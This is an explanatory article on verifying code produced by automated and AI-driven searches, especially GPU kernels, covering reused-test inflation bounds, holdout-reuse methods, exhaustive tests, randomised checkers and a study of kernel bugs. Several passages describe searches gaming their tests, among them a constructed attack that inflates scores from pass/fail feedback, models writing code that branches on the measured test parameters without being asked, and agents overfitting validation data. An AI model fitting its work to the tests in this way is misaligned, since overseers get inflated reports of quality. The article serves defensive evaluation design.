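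Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming problems. They let models try repeatedly until a program passed the problem's original tests, then checked that program with a much larger suite. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, so some models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted points for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that passes only after many attempts is more likely to be wrong.

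### Tests that the search reuses

If all 10,000 candidates had existed before the tester drew any tests, they could share one set of 1,220 tests. The calculation above adds up the candidates' chances of passing, and that sum is valid even if they all run on the same tests.

The guarantee from a clean run stops being valid when the test results influence later candidates. The searcher then uses the first candidate's results to write the second, which may pass because it fits these particular tests.

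Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this inflation in a different kind of search, in which small language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. The loop kept any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of items. With 16 items in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items, and with 256 the gap was 1 to 5 points. Kernel searches often measure speed on fewer than 16 configurations, although their scores may be less noisy.

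### Counting the candidates that feedback could lead to

Gallego proves a limit on this inflation that holds for any search strategy. It depends on the leakage *k*, which is the number of bits about the test results that the searcher receives during the search. The other quantities are:

- *N*, the number of tests, which the tester draws independently before the search starts.
- *B*, the range of possible scores on one test. If the score is a percentage of the hardware's maximum speed, *B* is 100 points.
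- *β*, the probability with which the limit may fail, such as 0.05.

With probability at least 1 − *β*, no candidate's measured average exceeds its true average over the test distribution by more than

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

The proof reduces the problem of reused tests to one of luck among many candidates. Once the searcher's own random choices are fixed, each new candidate depends only on the feedback so far. If that feedback is one bit per round, there is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates and four possible third ones. Over ten rounds this makes 1,023 possible candidates, or 1,024 with the starting program. The test results determine which of these the search writes, but the full list doesn't depend on the tests.

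In the same way, *k* bits can lead to at most 2<sup>*k*+1</sup> candidates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any one candidate's measured average is at least *r* too high is at most e<sup>−2*Nr*²/*B*²</sup>. Multiplying this by 2<sup>*k*+1</sup>, setting the product equal to *β* and solving for *r* gives the formula.

Gallego considers a ten-round search on three configurations, like those in the kernel experiment. At one bit per round and 95% confidence, the limit on inflation, *r*, is 1.33*B*. No score can be inflated by more than its range, *B*, so this limit rules nothing out. Reducing *r* to 0.1*B* would take about 530 configurations.

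The actual harness returned three speeds per round as 64-bit numbers, which makes *k* 1,920, so the same precision would take about 67,000 configurations. This overstates the problem somewhat, because most digits of a timing are noise and don't help the searcher. The weak limit means that three configurations are too few to rule out inflated scores, but it isn't evidence that the scores were inflated.

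The same counting gives a better result for correctness, where the winning candidate has passed every test. If the feedback could have led to *M* candidates, the limit on the winner's failure rate is ln(*M*/*β*)/*N*, with no square root. The table shows how many clean tests a search with 10,000 candidates needs for a limit of 1% at 95% confidence:

| How the search uses these tests | Clean tests needed |
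|---|---|
| Only the winner takes them, after the search | 300 |
| All candidates take them, but no result influences a later candidate | 1,220 |
| The searcher learns which candidates pass, and stops at the fifth pass | 4,400 |
| The searcher learns which candidates pass, and never stops early | 690,000 |

The last two rows differ so much because a record with few passes can take few forms. If the search stops at the fifth pass, the searcher's choices depend only on where the earlier passes fell, so there are about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> possible candidates. Without that stopping rule, there are about 2<sup>10,000</sup>.

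### How a search can inflate its score

Gallego also proves a lower bound, which shows that a search can inflate its score at about the rate the upper bound allows. The bound assumes that a program can recognise which of *m* equally likely groups a test belongs to, and can score *σ* points above or below a baseline on any group it chooses. A kernel can do this by reading its size parameter and branching to well-tuned or poorly tuned code.

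The attack pairs up the groups. For each pair, the searcher submits a candidate that scores *σ* above the baseline on the first group, *σ* below it on the second, and exactly at the baseline elsewhere. The harness returns one bit indicating whether this candidate beats the baseline program. The searcher learns from that bit which of the two groups has more tests in the set. The final candidate does well on the larger group of every pair and badly on the smaller one.

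Its true average equals the baseline's, because the groups are equally likely in the test distribution. But its measured average is higher, by an expected amount of at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

provided there are at least four tests per group.

With 48 tests in 12 groups, each group has four tests on average. If one pair of groups happens to have six tests in the first and three in the second, favouring the first adds 3*σ*/48 to the score. Six comparisons decide which group to favour in each of the six pairs. With *σ* at half the range of scores, the formula guarantees about 3 points of inflation on a scale of 100, and the attack gained about 14 in Gallego's simulation. The upper bound for six bits and 48 tests is 29 points, only about twice the simulated gain.

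Both bounds grow with the square root of *k*/*N*, so a better proof couldn't remove the penalty for feedback in the general case. The attack is artificial, and an ordinary search doesn't try to count the tests in each group. But the models in the kernel experiment wrote code that branched on the measured parameters without being asked to.

### Configurations that a program cannot guess

The attack weakens if programs can only single out individual configurations and none of these is likely to appear in the tests. Suppose each candidate treats at most *L* named configurations specially, and no configuration has a probability above *μ*. Gallego proves that the expected inflation is then at most

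$$2\sigma L\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{N}}$$

however the search chooses its winner. When *μ* is tiny, a branch for one named configuration almost never affects a measured score, so the search gains little by adding it.

For the Kyber transform, for example, published standards list only a few moduli, so a program can have a branch for each, but the transform's size could come from a range of about 100,000 values. With 2,048 tests and 128 named sizes, the inflation is at most 0.018*σ*. If programs could instead recognise 128 equally likely groups, the attack would gain at least 0.031*σ*, and it gained about 0.14*σ* in simulation.

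Gallego suggests drawing sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale and avoiding powers of two. The range then has to start high enough that no single length is drawn often. If lengths run from 1 to 100,000 with probabilities proportional to 1/length, about 8% of the draws have length 1, and any program could have a branch for that case. The tester can still use boundary lengths such as 1, 3 and 7 to reject candidates, as long as the limit on the failure rate comes from separate draws that are hard to guess.

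This result does not cover programs that recognise ranges instead of single values. A kernel can check whether a size is above 50,000 without knowing which sizes the tester will draw. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values and 50 bits of feedback, splitting the values into ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as naming single values.

It also does not cover methods that suit the measured data, such as the kernel that was fast only when points were spread evenly over the buckets. A bound that assumes a single distribution cannot predict what happens when the data change.

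### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

These arguments come from adaptive data analysis, which studies what happens when people choose each new analysis after seeing earlier results on the same data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 random attributes for each data point and labelled the points at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They built a classifier from 500 attributes whose correlation with the labels had the same sign in the training data and the held-out data. It scored over 63% on the held-out data because they had already used that data to choose the attributes.

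Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the training data freely but limits access to the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a score, Thresholdout compares the averages on the two datasets. If they are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns little more than that the two agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, which hides the influence of any single data point. It stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy averages. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

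A kernel harness could work similarly, showing the searcher one set of tests in full and reporting on a protected set only when the two sets' results disagree.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for machine learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions and see their scores on hidden labels. The method releases a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, 100 submissions leak at most about 144 bits by their formula, compared with up to 6,400 for a hundred 64-bit scores.

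Blum and Hardt tested their Ladder leaderboard against an attack that needs no machine learning. The attacker submits random guesses at the hidden labels, keeps those that get more than half the scored labels right, and takes a majority vote among them. The vote combines their small advantages over chance. When the competition returns precise scores, the gap between the reported score and true accuracy can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, though the final guess is no better than chance on labels outside the scored set. The Ladder showed only a small bias, because each new best score is harder to beat and the attacker soon stops learning anything.

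Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition, but not that it was needed.

The protection is weaker when one contestant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same concern applies to parallel kernel searches that share their results.

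### What each defence costs the search

Fresh tests are much easier to obtain for kernels than for most machine learning tasks, because a harness can generate new arrays, whereas a medical study may need new patients. At 10 milliseconds each, 1,220 tests take about 12 seconds. Rejecting a candidate that fails on 1% of inputs takes about 100 tests on average. The harness can also return every counterexample in full, because the next candidate will be tested on new inputs. With a reused set, returning a counterexample reveals one of the tests and leaks information about the others.

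Fresh draws don't remove luck from speed comparisons. Hu and Tang analyse a search in which every proposal is slightly worse than the current program. Measurement noise makes some proposals look better, so the program gets worse over time even though each replacement looks like an improvement. In the one setting where they tried drawing a new set each round, with three runs, the final result was no better than with a reused set. For correctness, the harness can reduce the role of luck by retesting the current best program on each new draw. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests and a 0.24% chance of passing 600.

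A single round of testing after the search ends leaves the search unrestricted. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lets its search change hypotheses, code and data freely, then scores the frozen selections once. For a kernel, 300 clean tests are enough to support a 1% limit on its failure rate, regardless of how the search found it. But the results come too late to guide the search. If the winner fails, the tester needs new tests for the next attempt and has to allow for the number of attempts. Ten attempts would need about 530 tests each for less than a 5% total risk of accepting a kernel with a 1% failure rate.

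Two experiments found little sign that coarse feedback slows the search. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop machine learning models for eight datasets. Some agents received a numerical score for each model, while others learned only whether it beat the best so far. The second group did at least as well on held-out data for all eight.

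The agents with numerical scores didn't overfit noticeably either, so the worst case in the theory may be rare in practice. But each dataset had at least 5,000 validation examples, far more than the number of configurations in most kernel searches. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A kernel searcher whose prompt contains the code that generates the test inputs falls somewhere between these two cases.

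Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, returned only the decision on which candidate, if any, would replace the current program. Their method, REUSE, counts the possible sequences of decisions and demands stronger evidence as that number grows. They tested it on a language model that made changes to a program for classifying forest land, with eight proposals per round for 200 rounds:

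| Rule, with 2,000 reused examples | Replacements in 30 runs | Replacements that were no better | Final gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best-scoring proposal | About 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Correct for the number of comparisons only | About 40 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | About 96 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE avoided false improvements with almost no loss in the final result. The simpler correction also avoided them, even though it doesn't account for later proposals adapting to earlier results, so the experiment doesn't show that REUSE needs to account for this. REUSE gained more, probably because it accepts weaker evidence in early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. The drawback is that it rejects small improvements late in a search. The model also had full feedback on 20,000 separate development examples, which probably made the coarse feedback easier to work with.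 A kernel searcher could get the same help from a set of open tests.

Keeping the test distribution secret prevents the searcher from writing branches for known test configurations. It also prevents legitimate specialisation, because a secret test with 65 channels would wrongly reject a kernel that only has to handle 64. The tester should therefore publish the promised domain and keep secret only how often each configuration appears within it. Giving the search pass or fail results still reveals some information about these frequencies. Users can't judge whether the tests resemble their workload until the tester publishes the distribution, and the next search then needs a new one.

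### Faults that random tests almost never reach

All of these methods protect the estimate of a candidate's average performance on the test distribution. A fault on inputs that almost never occur in that distribution hardly affects the average, so even an accurate estimate doesn't reveal the fault.

A search for speed can favour such a fault. A softmax kernel that never subtracts the row's maximum saves work. In 32-bit arithmetic, it goes wrong only for values above about 88.7, and the chance of drawing a value that large from a standard normal distribution is below 1 in 10<sup>1,700</sup>. The kernel will pass fresh tests, reused tests and a secret final test with inputs from that distribution, and the resulting limits on its failure rate will be correct.

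Drawing a wider range of values exposes this fault, but would almost never expose one that occurs at only a single 64-bit integer, as in the earlier example. Ordinary use would probably never trigger such a fault either, but an attacker who knows the integer can trigger it at will. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a machine learning model can plant a fault that no efficient test will detect.

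## Problems where a few tests, or a check of each answer, are enough

An arbitrary program may treat one input differently from all others, so random testing can miss a fault there. For some functions and some kinds of program, the tester can rule this out, and the resulting guarantee holds regardless of how the search found the candidate.

### Testing every input

A function of one 32-bit number has 4,294,967,296 possible inputs, few enough for a harness to run them all. Oil Shell's *float_test.cc*, a test program for printing floating-point numbers, contains code that does this by treating each number's 32 bits as a whole number and counting upwards. According to a comment in the file, this took 12 minutes on a single thread, or about 6 million inputs a second. About 17 million of the bit patterns represent NaN, so the harness still needs a rule for handling them.

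Such a test will certainly expose the hardshrink kernel's fault at exactly 0.5. The harness can also return every result to the searcher, because a candidate that passes all the tests is correct on all inputs.

However, a kernel applies its function to whole arrays and may not process every position the same way. The hypothetical ReLU kernel that works in groups of four and copies leftover entries unchanged would pass on an array of all 4.3 billion values, because that length is a multiple of four and leaves no entries over. The tester also has to run every value through the code that handles leftover entries.

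Two 32-bit arguments have 2<sup>64</sup> combinations, which would take about 98,000 years to test at the same rate. Watanabe (2015) quotes a mailing-list estimate of 50 years for a single 64-bit number, which has as many possible values, but that assumes about 12 billion tests a second. Two 16-bit arguments have only 4.3 billion combinations, so exhaustive testing is practical for a kernel that adds two fp16 arrays.

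### Sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares the values at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. *An Improved Subsumption Testing Algorithm for the Optimal-Size Sorting Network Problem* (2017) gives a network for four values with the comparators (1,2), (3,4), (2,4), (1,3) and (2,3). On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, the first two comparators produce 0, 1, 0, 1. The next two change nothing, and the last swaps the middle values to give 0, 0, 1, 1.

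A comparator network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every sequence of numbers. This is the zero-one principle. A network for four values therefore needs at most 16 tests. Five of the 16 sequences are already sorted, and comparators don't change a sorted sequence, so the other 11 are enough. In general, the principle replaces *n*! orderings with 2<sup>*n*</sup> binary sequences, as *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) explains.

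Leaving out the last comparator shows why this works. The network then turns 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 3, 2, 4, with the 3 ahead of the 2. Replacing every number from 3 upwards with 1 and every smaller number with 0 turns the input into 1, 0, 1, 0 and the output into 0, 1, 0, 1, which is also out of order. The same kind of replacement works for any failure, because a comparator gives the same result whether the numbers are replaced before or after it. So if a network fails to sort some input, it also fails to sort some binary input.

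*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI agent that searched for a small sorting network for 31 values. There are about 8 × 10<sup>33</sup> orderings of 31 numbers, but the verifier had to test only the 2.1 billion binary sequences of that length, which took about 8 to 15 seconds. The search found a network of 180 comparators, equalling the record.

The proof applies only if the candidate is a list of comparators. Ordinary code could pass every binary test by counting the 1s in its input and returning that many 1s after the 0s, but still be unable to sort anything else. A harness can prevent this by accepting only a list of positions to compare.

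### AlphaDev's sorting programs

AlphaDev, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for short machine-code programs, including ones that sort a few numbers. In the older code that Justine (2023) lists, each comparator takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves, which copy a value only if the comparison had a particular result. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaDev found ways to save an instruction. One way is to output the smaller of A and B where the standard network takes the smallest of A, B and C. This is safe because an earlier comparator has ensured that B is no larger than C.

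With such shortcuts, the program is no longer a plain list of comparators, and the ordinary zero-one principle doesn't cover it. A different argument does. If a program only compares its inputs with each other and moves them around, its behaviour depends only on their order, including ties. Three numbers have 13 possible order patterns, so 13 tests are enough. Mankowitz and colleagues had to test 4,683 sequences for six numbers and 47,293 for seven, which are the numbers of order patterns. To reduce this, they proved an "Assembly zero-one principle" for a defined class of machine-code programs:

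| Numbers to sort | Order patterns | Binary sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 47,293 | 128 |

The binary tests are enough if each output is some combination of minimums and maximums of the inputs, but not for every program that compares and moves numbers. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives a 15-instruction program for sorting three numbers, two instructions shorter than AlphaDev's. It makes three comparisons and uses the results to look up each number's destination in a table. Some table entries apply only when the numbers are strictly descending, as in 3, 2, 1. No binary sequence of length three is strictly descending, so a mistake in those entries would pass all eight binary tests, but testing the 13 order patterns would expose it.

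Neri's program also shows a limit of the order-pattern argument, which assumes that the program and the tester order numbers the same way. The function takes signed integers but compares them using the processor's carry flag, which treats them as unsigned, so −1 counts as about 4.3 billion. The program sorts all 13 patterns of positive numbers correctly but turns −1, 0, 1 into 0, 1, −1.

Mankowitz and colleagues had no such argument for VarInt, a routine that decodes whole numbers from a compact format. They checked AlphaDev's version on 80 inputs covering common uses. A five-byte input has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and testing them all at 6 million a second would take about two days.

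### Formulas that cannot be wrong in only a few places

Random tests can give near-certainty that two programs are equivalent if both only add, subtract and multiply, because their outputs are then polynomials in the inputs. Suppose the reference computes (*x* + *y*)² and the candidate computes *x*² + *y*², so their outputs differ by 2*xy*. The tester can run both programs modulo a prime *p*, where the only numbers are 0 to *p* − 1 and there is no rounding. With *p* = 101, the difference is 0 only when *x* or *y* is 0, which is true for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs. One random test therefore exposes the mistake 98% of the time.

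The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the general rule. If two polynomials differ and their difference has degree *d* (the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, counting repeats), then they agree at a random point with probability at most

$$\frac{d}{p}$$

In the example, this bound is 2/101, or 1.98%, and the true figure is 1.97%. With a prime near 2 billion, the chance that a single test misses a difference of degree 2 is at most about 1 in a billion. Even if a search submits 10,000 wrong candidates and the harness draws a fresh input for each, the chance that any of them passes is at most about 1 in 100,000.

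The lemma works because a polynomial of low degree that is zero almost everywhere must be zero everywhere. Code with branches, however, can be wrong on only a few inputs. For example, a candidate that computes (*x* + *y*)² except when *x* = 7 is correct for 100 of the 101 values of *x*. The tester therefore has to know from the form of the code that it contains no branches like this. For arbitrary programs, only the weaker bounds of the previous two sections apply.

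### Tensor programs in Mirage

*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of test to programs that operate on arrays. Mirage searches for faster ways to divide a computation among GPU kernels, blocks and threads. Its candidates are graphs of known operations rather than free-form code, and it compares them with the original program on random inputs in modular arithmetic.

Neural networks also use division and exponentials. Dividing modulo a prime means multiplying by an inverse. Modulo 7, for example, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves remainder 1. A candidate that replaces 3/2 + 5/2 with (3 + 5)/2 still gives 4.

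Mirage replaces *e*<sup>*x*</sup> with *ω*<sup>*x*</sup>, where *ω* is a number whose powers modulo *p* repeat every *q* steps, and *q* is a second prime. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 7 are 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, 1, so *q* is 3. The replacement preserves the rule that *e*<sup>*x*+*y*</sup> = *e*<sup>*x*</sup>*e*<sup>*y*</sup>, which many optimisations use. Mirage calculates exponents modulo *q* but has the result of an exponential only modulo *p*, so it cannot use that result as another exponent.

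This is why the programs must belong to a restricted class, which Wu and colleagues call LAX. It allows division, operations that are linear in each input (such as matrix multiplication), and at most one exponential on any path from input to output. ReLU is outside the class because it depends on which of two numbers is larger, and modular arithmetic has no useful notion of order.

The guarantee is weaker with exponentials. If the difference between two programs has *k* exponential terms, the theorem allows a wrong candidate to pass one test with probability close to 1 − 1/*k*. With 1,000 terms, reducing the risk to one in a million would take about 14,000 tests. The theorem also requires *q* to be larger than *dk*<sup>4</sup>, which is at least a trillion here.

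Mirage runs only one test, with *p* = 227 and *q* = 113, and for these values the theorem covers at most three terms. Wu and colleagues had not seen the test accept a wrong program, and they planned a full check of the final winning program. Until that check is done, the test is a useful filter, but it lacks the theorem's guarantee.

Modular tests need no tolerance, so they can expose faults that floating-point tests miss. In modular arithmetic, the softmax kernel with the wrong filler gives a wrong answer for a row of three on every input where both divisions are possible. In floating point, large values hide the error.

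They also don't check rounding or overflow. A softmax that never subtracts the row's maximum uses a correct formula, so it would pass even though it overflows on large values. Mirage also has separate modular and floating-point implementations of each operation, and users run the floating-point one. A missing barrier or a wrong array index in the floating-point code would not affect the modular test.

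### Checking a matrix product

A program can also check each answer as it arrives, before using it. Freivalds' check does this for matrix multiplication. Given matrices *A* and *B* and a claimed product *C*, it draws a random vector *r* of 0s and 1s and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}$$

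The last entry of *C* should be 8. There are four possible vectors:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Caught |

In the worst case, half of the vectors expose the error, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose an entry in column *j* of *C* is wrong, and pair up the vectors that differ only in position *j*. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in the faulty row by the size of the error, so at most one vector in each pair can give a mismatch of zero. A wrong product therefore passes *t* independent trials with probability at most 2<sup>−*t*</sup>, which is less than one in a million for twenty trials.

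Each trial takes three matrix–vector products, or about 6*n*² operations, compared with 2*n*³ for a full multiplication. At *n* = 4,096, twenty trials add about 1.5% to the arithmetic. The check needs no reference output and works for any candidate code. If a check fails, the program can run the reference instead, so the fault slows the program but doesn't produce a wrong answer.

The program must draw *r* after the candidate has returned *C*. If the candidate had access to *r* beforehand and *r* was (1, 0), it could fill the second column of *C* with anything and still pass.

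Freivalds' check needs no tolerance in integer arithmetic. With floating point, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ slightly even when *C* is correct, so the comparison has to allow some difference *τ*. By the pairing argument, each trial still has at least a one-in-two chance of catching an entry that is wrong by more than 2*τ*, but *τ* has to be fairly large because rounding errors add up. At *n* = 4,096, each element of *Cr* is the sum of about 2,048 entries of *C*, each with its own rounding error. If those errors are independent, their total is typically about 45 times as large as one of them. Running the check in 64-bit arithmetic removes the check's own rounding but not the errors already in *C*. The check is therefore good at catching a missing block of outputs but poor at catching a slight loss of accuracy.

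### Checking a sort

A sorted answer must be in order and must contain the same numbers as the input. The first property is easy to check. For the second, Bingmann, Marianczuk and Sanders (2020), in *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items*, choose a number *z* and calculate

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(z-a_i) \bmod p$$

before and after sorting. Reordering the numbers doesn't change the product. If the numbers themselves have changed modulo *p*, the two products are different polynomials in *z*, and by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma they agree at a random *z* with probability below *n*/*p*.

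For the input 3, 1, 2 and *z* = 5, the product is 2 × 4 × 3 = 24. An output of 1, 2, 2 gives 36 and fails. But a candidate with access to *z* could return −1, 1, 4, which is in order and also gives 6 × 4 × 1 = 24. At *z* = 6, the input gives 60 and this output gives 70, so it fails. Bingmann and colleagues used the check in benchmarks of their own sorting code, where an arbitrary *z* was enough. For code produced by a search, the checker should draw *z* at random after the candidate has returned its answer.

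### Program checkers and self-correction

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed a general theory of such checks. A program checker judges one answer at a time and may run the candidate on other inputs to do so. It must almost always accept if the candidate is correct on all inputs, and almost always reject if the answer being checked is wrong. If that answer is right but the candidate is wrong on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject. The checker's own work must take less time than computing the function, so it cannot simply solve the problem again.

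Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used a mostly correct program to get right answers on every input. Their method first tests the program and then corrects its outputs (summarised in Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, 2003). The clearest case is a linear function, for which *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*), such as multiplying a 64-bit integer by 5 in arithmetic that wraps around on overflow.

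The self-test draws random *x* and *y* and checks whether the candidate's answers satisfy this equation. *Sublinear Algorithms* (Raskhodnikova, 2020) covers the version for bit strings, in which a program that differs from every linear function on at least a fraction *ε* of inputs fails each test with probability at least *ε*. Passing shows only that the candidate is close to some linear function. A program that multiplies by 6 also passes, so the tester must also check a known value, such as *f*(1) = 5. If a reference is available, the tester can skip this step and compare the two programs on random inputs.

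The correction step then deals with rare faults. To find *f*(*x*), the corrector draws a random *r* and calculates

$$P(x+r)-P(r)$$

where *P* is the candidate. Both *x* + *r* and *r* are uniformly random, whatever *x* is. If *P* is wrong on a share *ε* of inputs, the result is wrong with probability at most 2*ε*. With *ε* at 1%, the majority of 11 such results is wrong about 3 times in 100 million.

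Suppose the candidate multiplies by 5 correctly except at one secret 64-bit integer, a fault that random tests would almost never reach. Even at that integer, the corrector gives a wrong result only if *r* is 0 or the integer itself, a chance of 2 in 2<sup>64</sup>, so the user gets a reliable answer without anyone having found the fault.

Each corrected result needs two runs of the candidate, so the candidate has to be more than twice as fast as the reference to be worth using. The same trick for matrices needs four multiplications:

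$$AB=(A+R)(B+S)-(A+R)S-R(B+S)+RS$$

The candidate's answers must also not depend on earlier calls, because a program that stored *r* could subtract it from *x* + *r* and recover *x*. Floating-point rounding can also make the correction fail. If *x* is 0.1 and *r* is 16,777,216, then *x* + *r* rounds to *r* in 32-bit arithmetic, and the corrected answer is 0. This kind of correction suits integer and modular code, such as cryptographic kernels, much better than neural networks.

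### Which kernels have a cheap check

A run-time check is worthwhile only if it costs much less than the kernel. That depends on how much computation the kernel does for each number it reads or writes:

| Kernel | Check of one answer | Cost compared with the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication | Freivalds' check | Much lower |
| Convolution with fixed weights | Random weighted sum of the outputs | Lower, if the matching input weights are calculated in advance |
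| Sorting a long array | Order and product | Usually lower |
| Attention | Recompute the weights and apply them to a random combination of the value columns | About half the arithmetic |
| Softmax, RMSNorm, ReLU | Recompute the outputs | About the same |

Checking attention takes a lot of computation because its output depends on a large matrix of weights that fast kernels never write to memory. The check has to recalculate these weights, which is about half of the original work.

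The kernels in the last row spend most of their time moving data, so any check that covers the whole answer takes about as long as running the kernel, because it has to read the input and output again. Checking that each softmax row adds up to 1 is simpler, but a kernel that sets all n entries in a row to 1/n would pass. ReLU can be tested exhaustively instead, provided the tester covers every path through the code. Softmax and RMSNorm take whole rows as input, so they have far too many possible inputs to test exhaustively.

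## Faults that comparing outputs misses, and proofs of equivalence

For kernels like softmax and RMSNorm, which have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively and no fast way to check their answers, only a proof can cover every input value. A proof can also cover behaviour that comparing outputs misses, such as writing to memory that belongs to another array.

### Bugs in published kernels

*Racer* (October 2026) describes a tool of the same name that compares two GPU kernels algebraically. The tool found 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown, in a test on 2,408 kernels from 41 GitHub repositories. Maintainers have fixed 29 of the new bugs and acknowledged four, and independent contributors have validated another eight.

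The developers sorted the bugs by the main reason ordinary tests miss them. Seven, like the hardshrink fault at exactly 0.5, appear only at input values that random tests rarely draw.

Eleven of the faults depend on something other than the array values, such as what the memory contained beforehand. One kernel, in the library Triton-distributed, sums an array by having each block add its partial sum to a single output cell. The code reserves memory for that cell but never sets it to 0. If the cell still holds a 7 from earlier use and the true sum is 10, the kernel returns 17. Newly reserved memory often happens to contain zeros, so the kernel can pass its tests. Other faults in this group depend on memory layouts or settings that the existing tests never vary.

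Six bugs cause writes outside the declared output. The fla library's kernel for the gradient of squared ReLU handles 4,096 elements per block. If the output has 64 elements, the kernel writes those correctly, then writes 4,032 more past the end of the array, overwriting whatever is there. A harness that compares only the 64 elements finds no difference.

The last six of these bugs cause errors smaller than the tolerance. One is in InstanceNorm, which normalises each channel of each example by its own mean and variance. The version in the library FlagGems stores

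$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}}$$

where *v* is the variance and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Later it needs *v* again, which is 1/*r*² − *ε*, but it calculates 1/*r*² + *ε*. The result is too large by 2*ε*. At PyTorch's default *ε* of 0.00001, that is 0.00002 for every input, while KernelBench's absolute tolerance alone is 0.0001. No choice of array values could make that test fail.

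This error probably would not build up over millions of training steps, although *Racer* warns that errors like it can. The kernel feeds the variance into a running average, and a constant error of 0.00002 in each entry can't make an ordinary average wrong by more than 0.00002. The formula is still wrong, and a user who set *ε* to 0.1 would get a variance too large by 0.2, so a tester who varied *ε* would catch the bug with an ordinary comparison.

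The other 52 bugs fall outside these four groups. Forty of them give wrong outputs that a comparison with an independent reference would catch if it ran the right configuration. For example, a log-softmax kernel in FlagGems always normalises along the last axis, even when the caller asks for a different one. The libraries' own tests missed such bugs because they never ran the faulty path, shared the faulty logic or left out a comparison. Of the remaining 12 bugs, seven are reads past the end of an array, four are data races and one is a kernel overwriting unused padding.

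### What exhaustive inputs and memory checkers would catch

Racer's developers estimate that a tester with unlimited computing power would catch 47 of the 82 bugs: the 40 that give wrong outputs and the seven at rare values. This assumes the tester has an independent reference, knows the configuration that triggers each bug, and tries every possible set of array values.

The developers made this estimate by judging each bug themselves, and they acknowledge that some other test might expose the remaining 35. The bugs are also an unrepresentative sample, because the developers' own tool, Racer, found them. Racer calculates with exact real numbers, so it can't find the rounding and overflow faults that tests often catch. The figure of 47 in 82 therefore can't be used to estimate the share of all kernel bugs that testing can find.

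Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer watches a program as it runs and reports invalid memory accesses and some data races. In the developers' runs, it caught 18 of the bugs:

| Why a test overlooks the bug | Bugs | Caught by trying all array values | Caught by Compute Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare input value | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Hidden state or unvaried setting | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Write outside the output | 6 | 0 | 3 |
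| Error below the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | 40 | 11 |
| **Total** | 82 | 47 | 18 |

Seven of the 11 bugs in the "Other" row are reads past the end of an array. Using both methods would therefore catch about 61 bugs. The remaining 21 include all four data races and all six errors below the tolerance.

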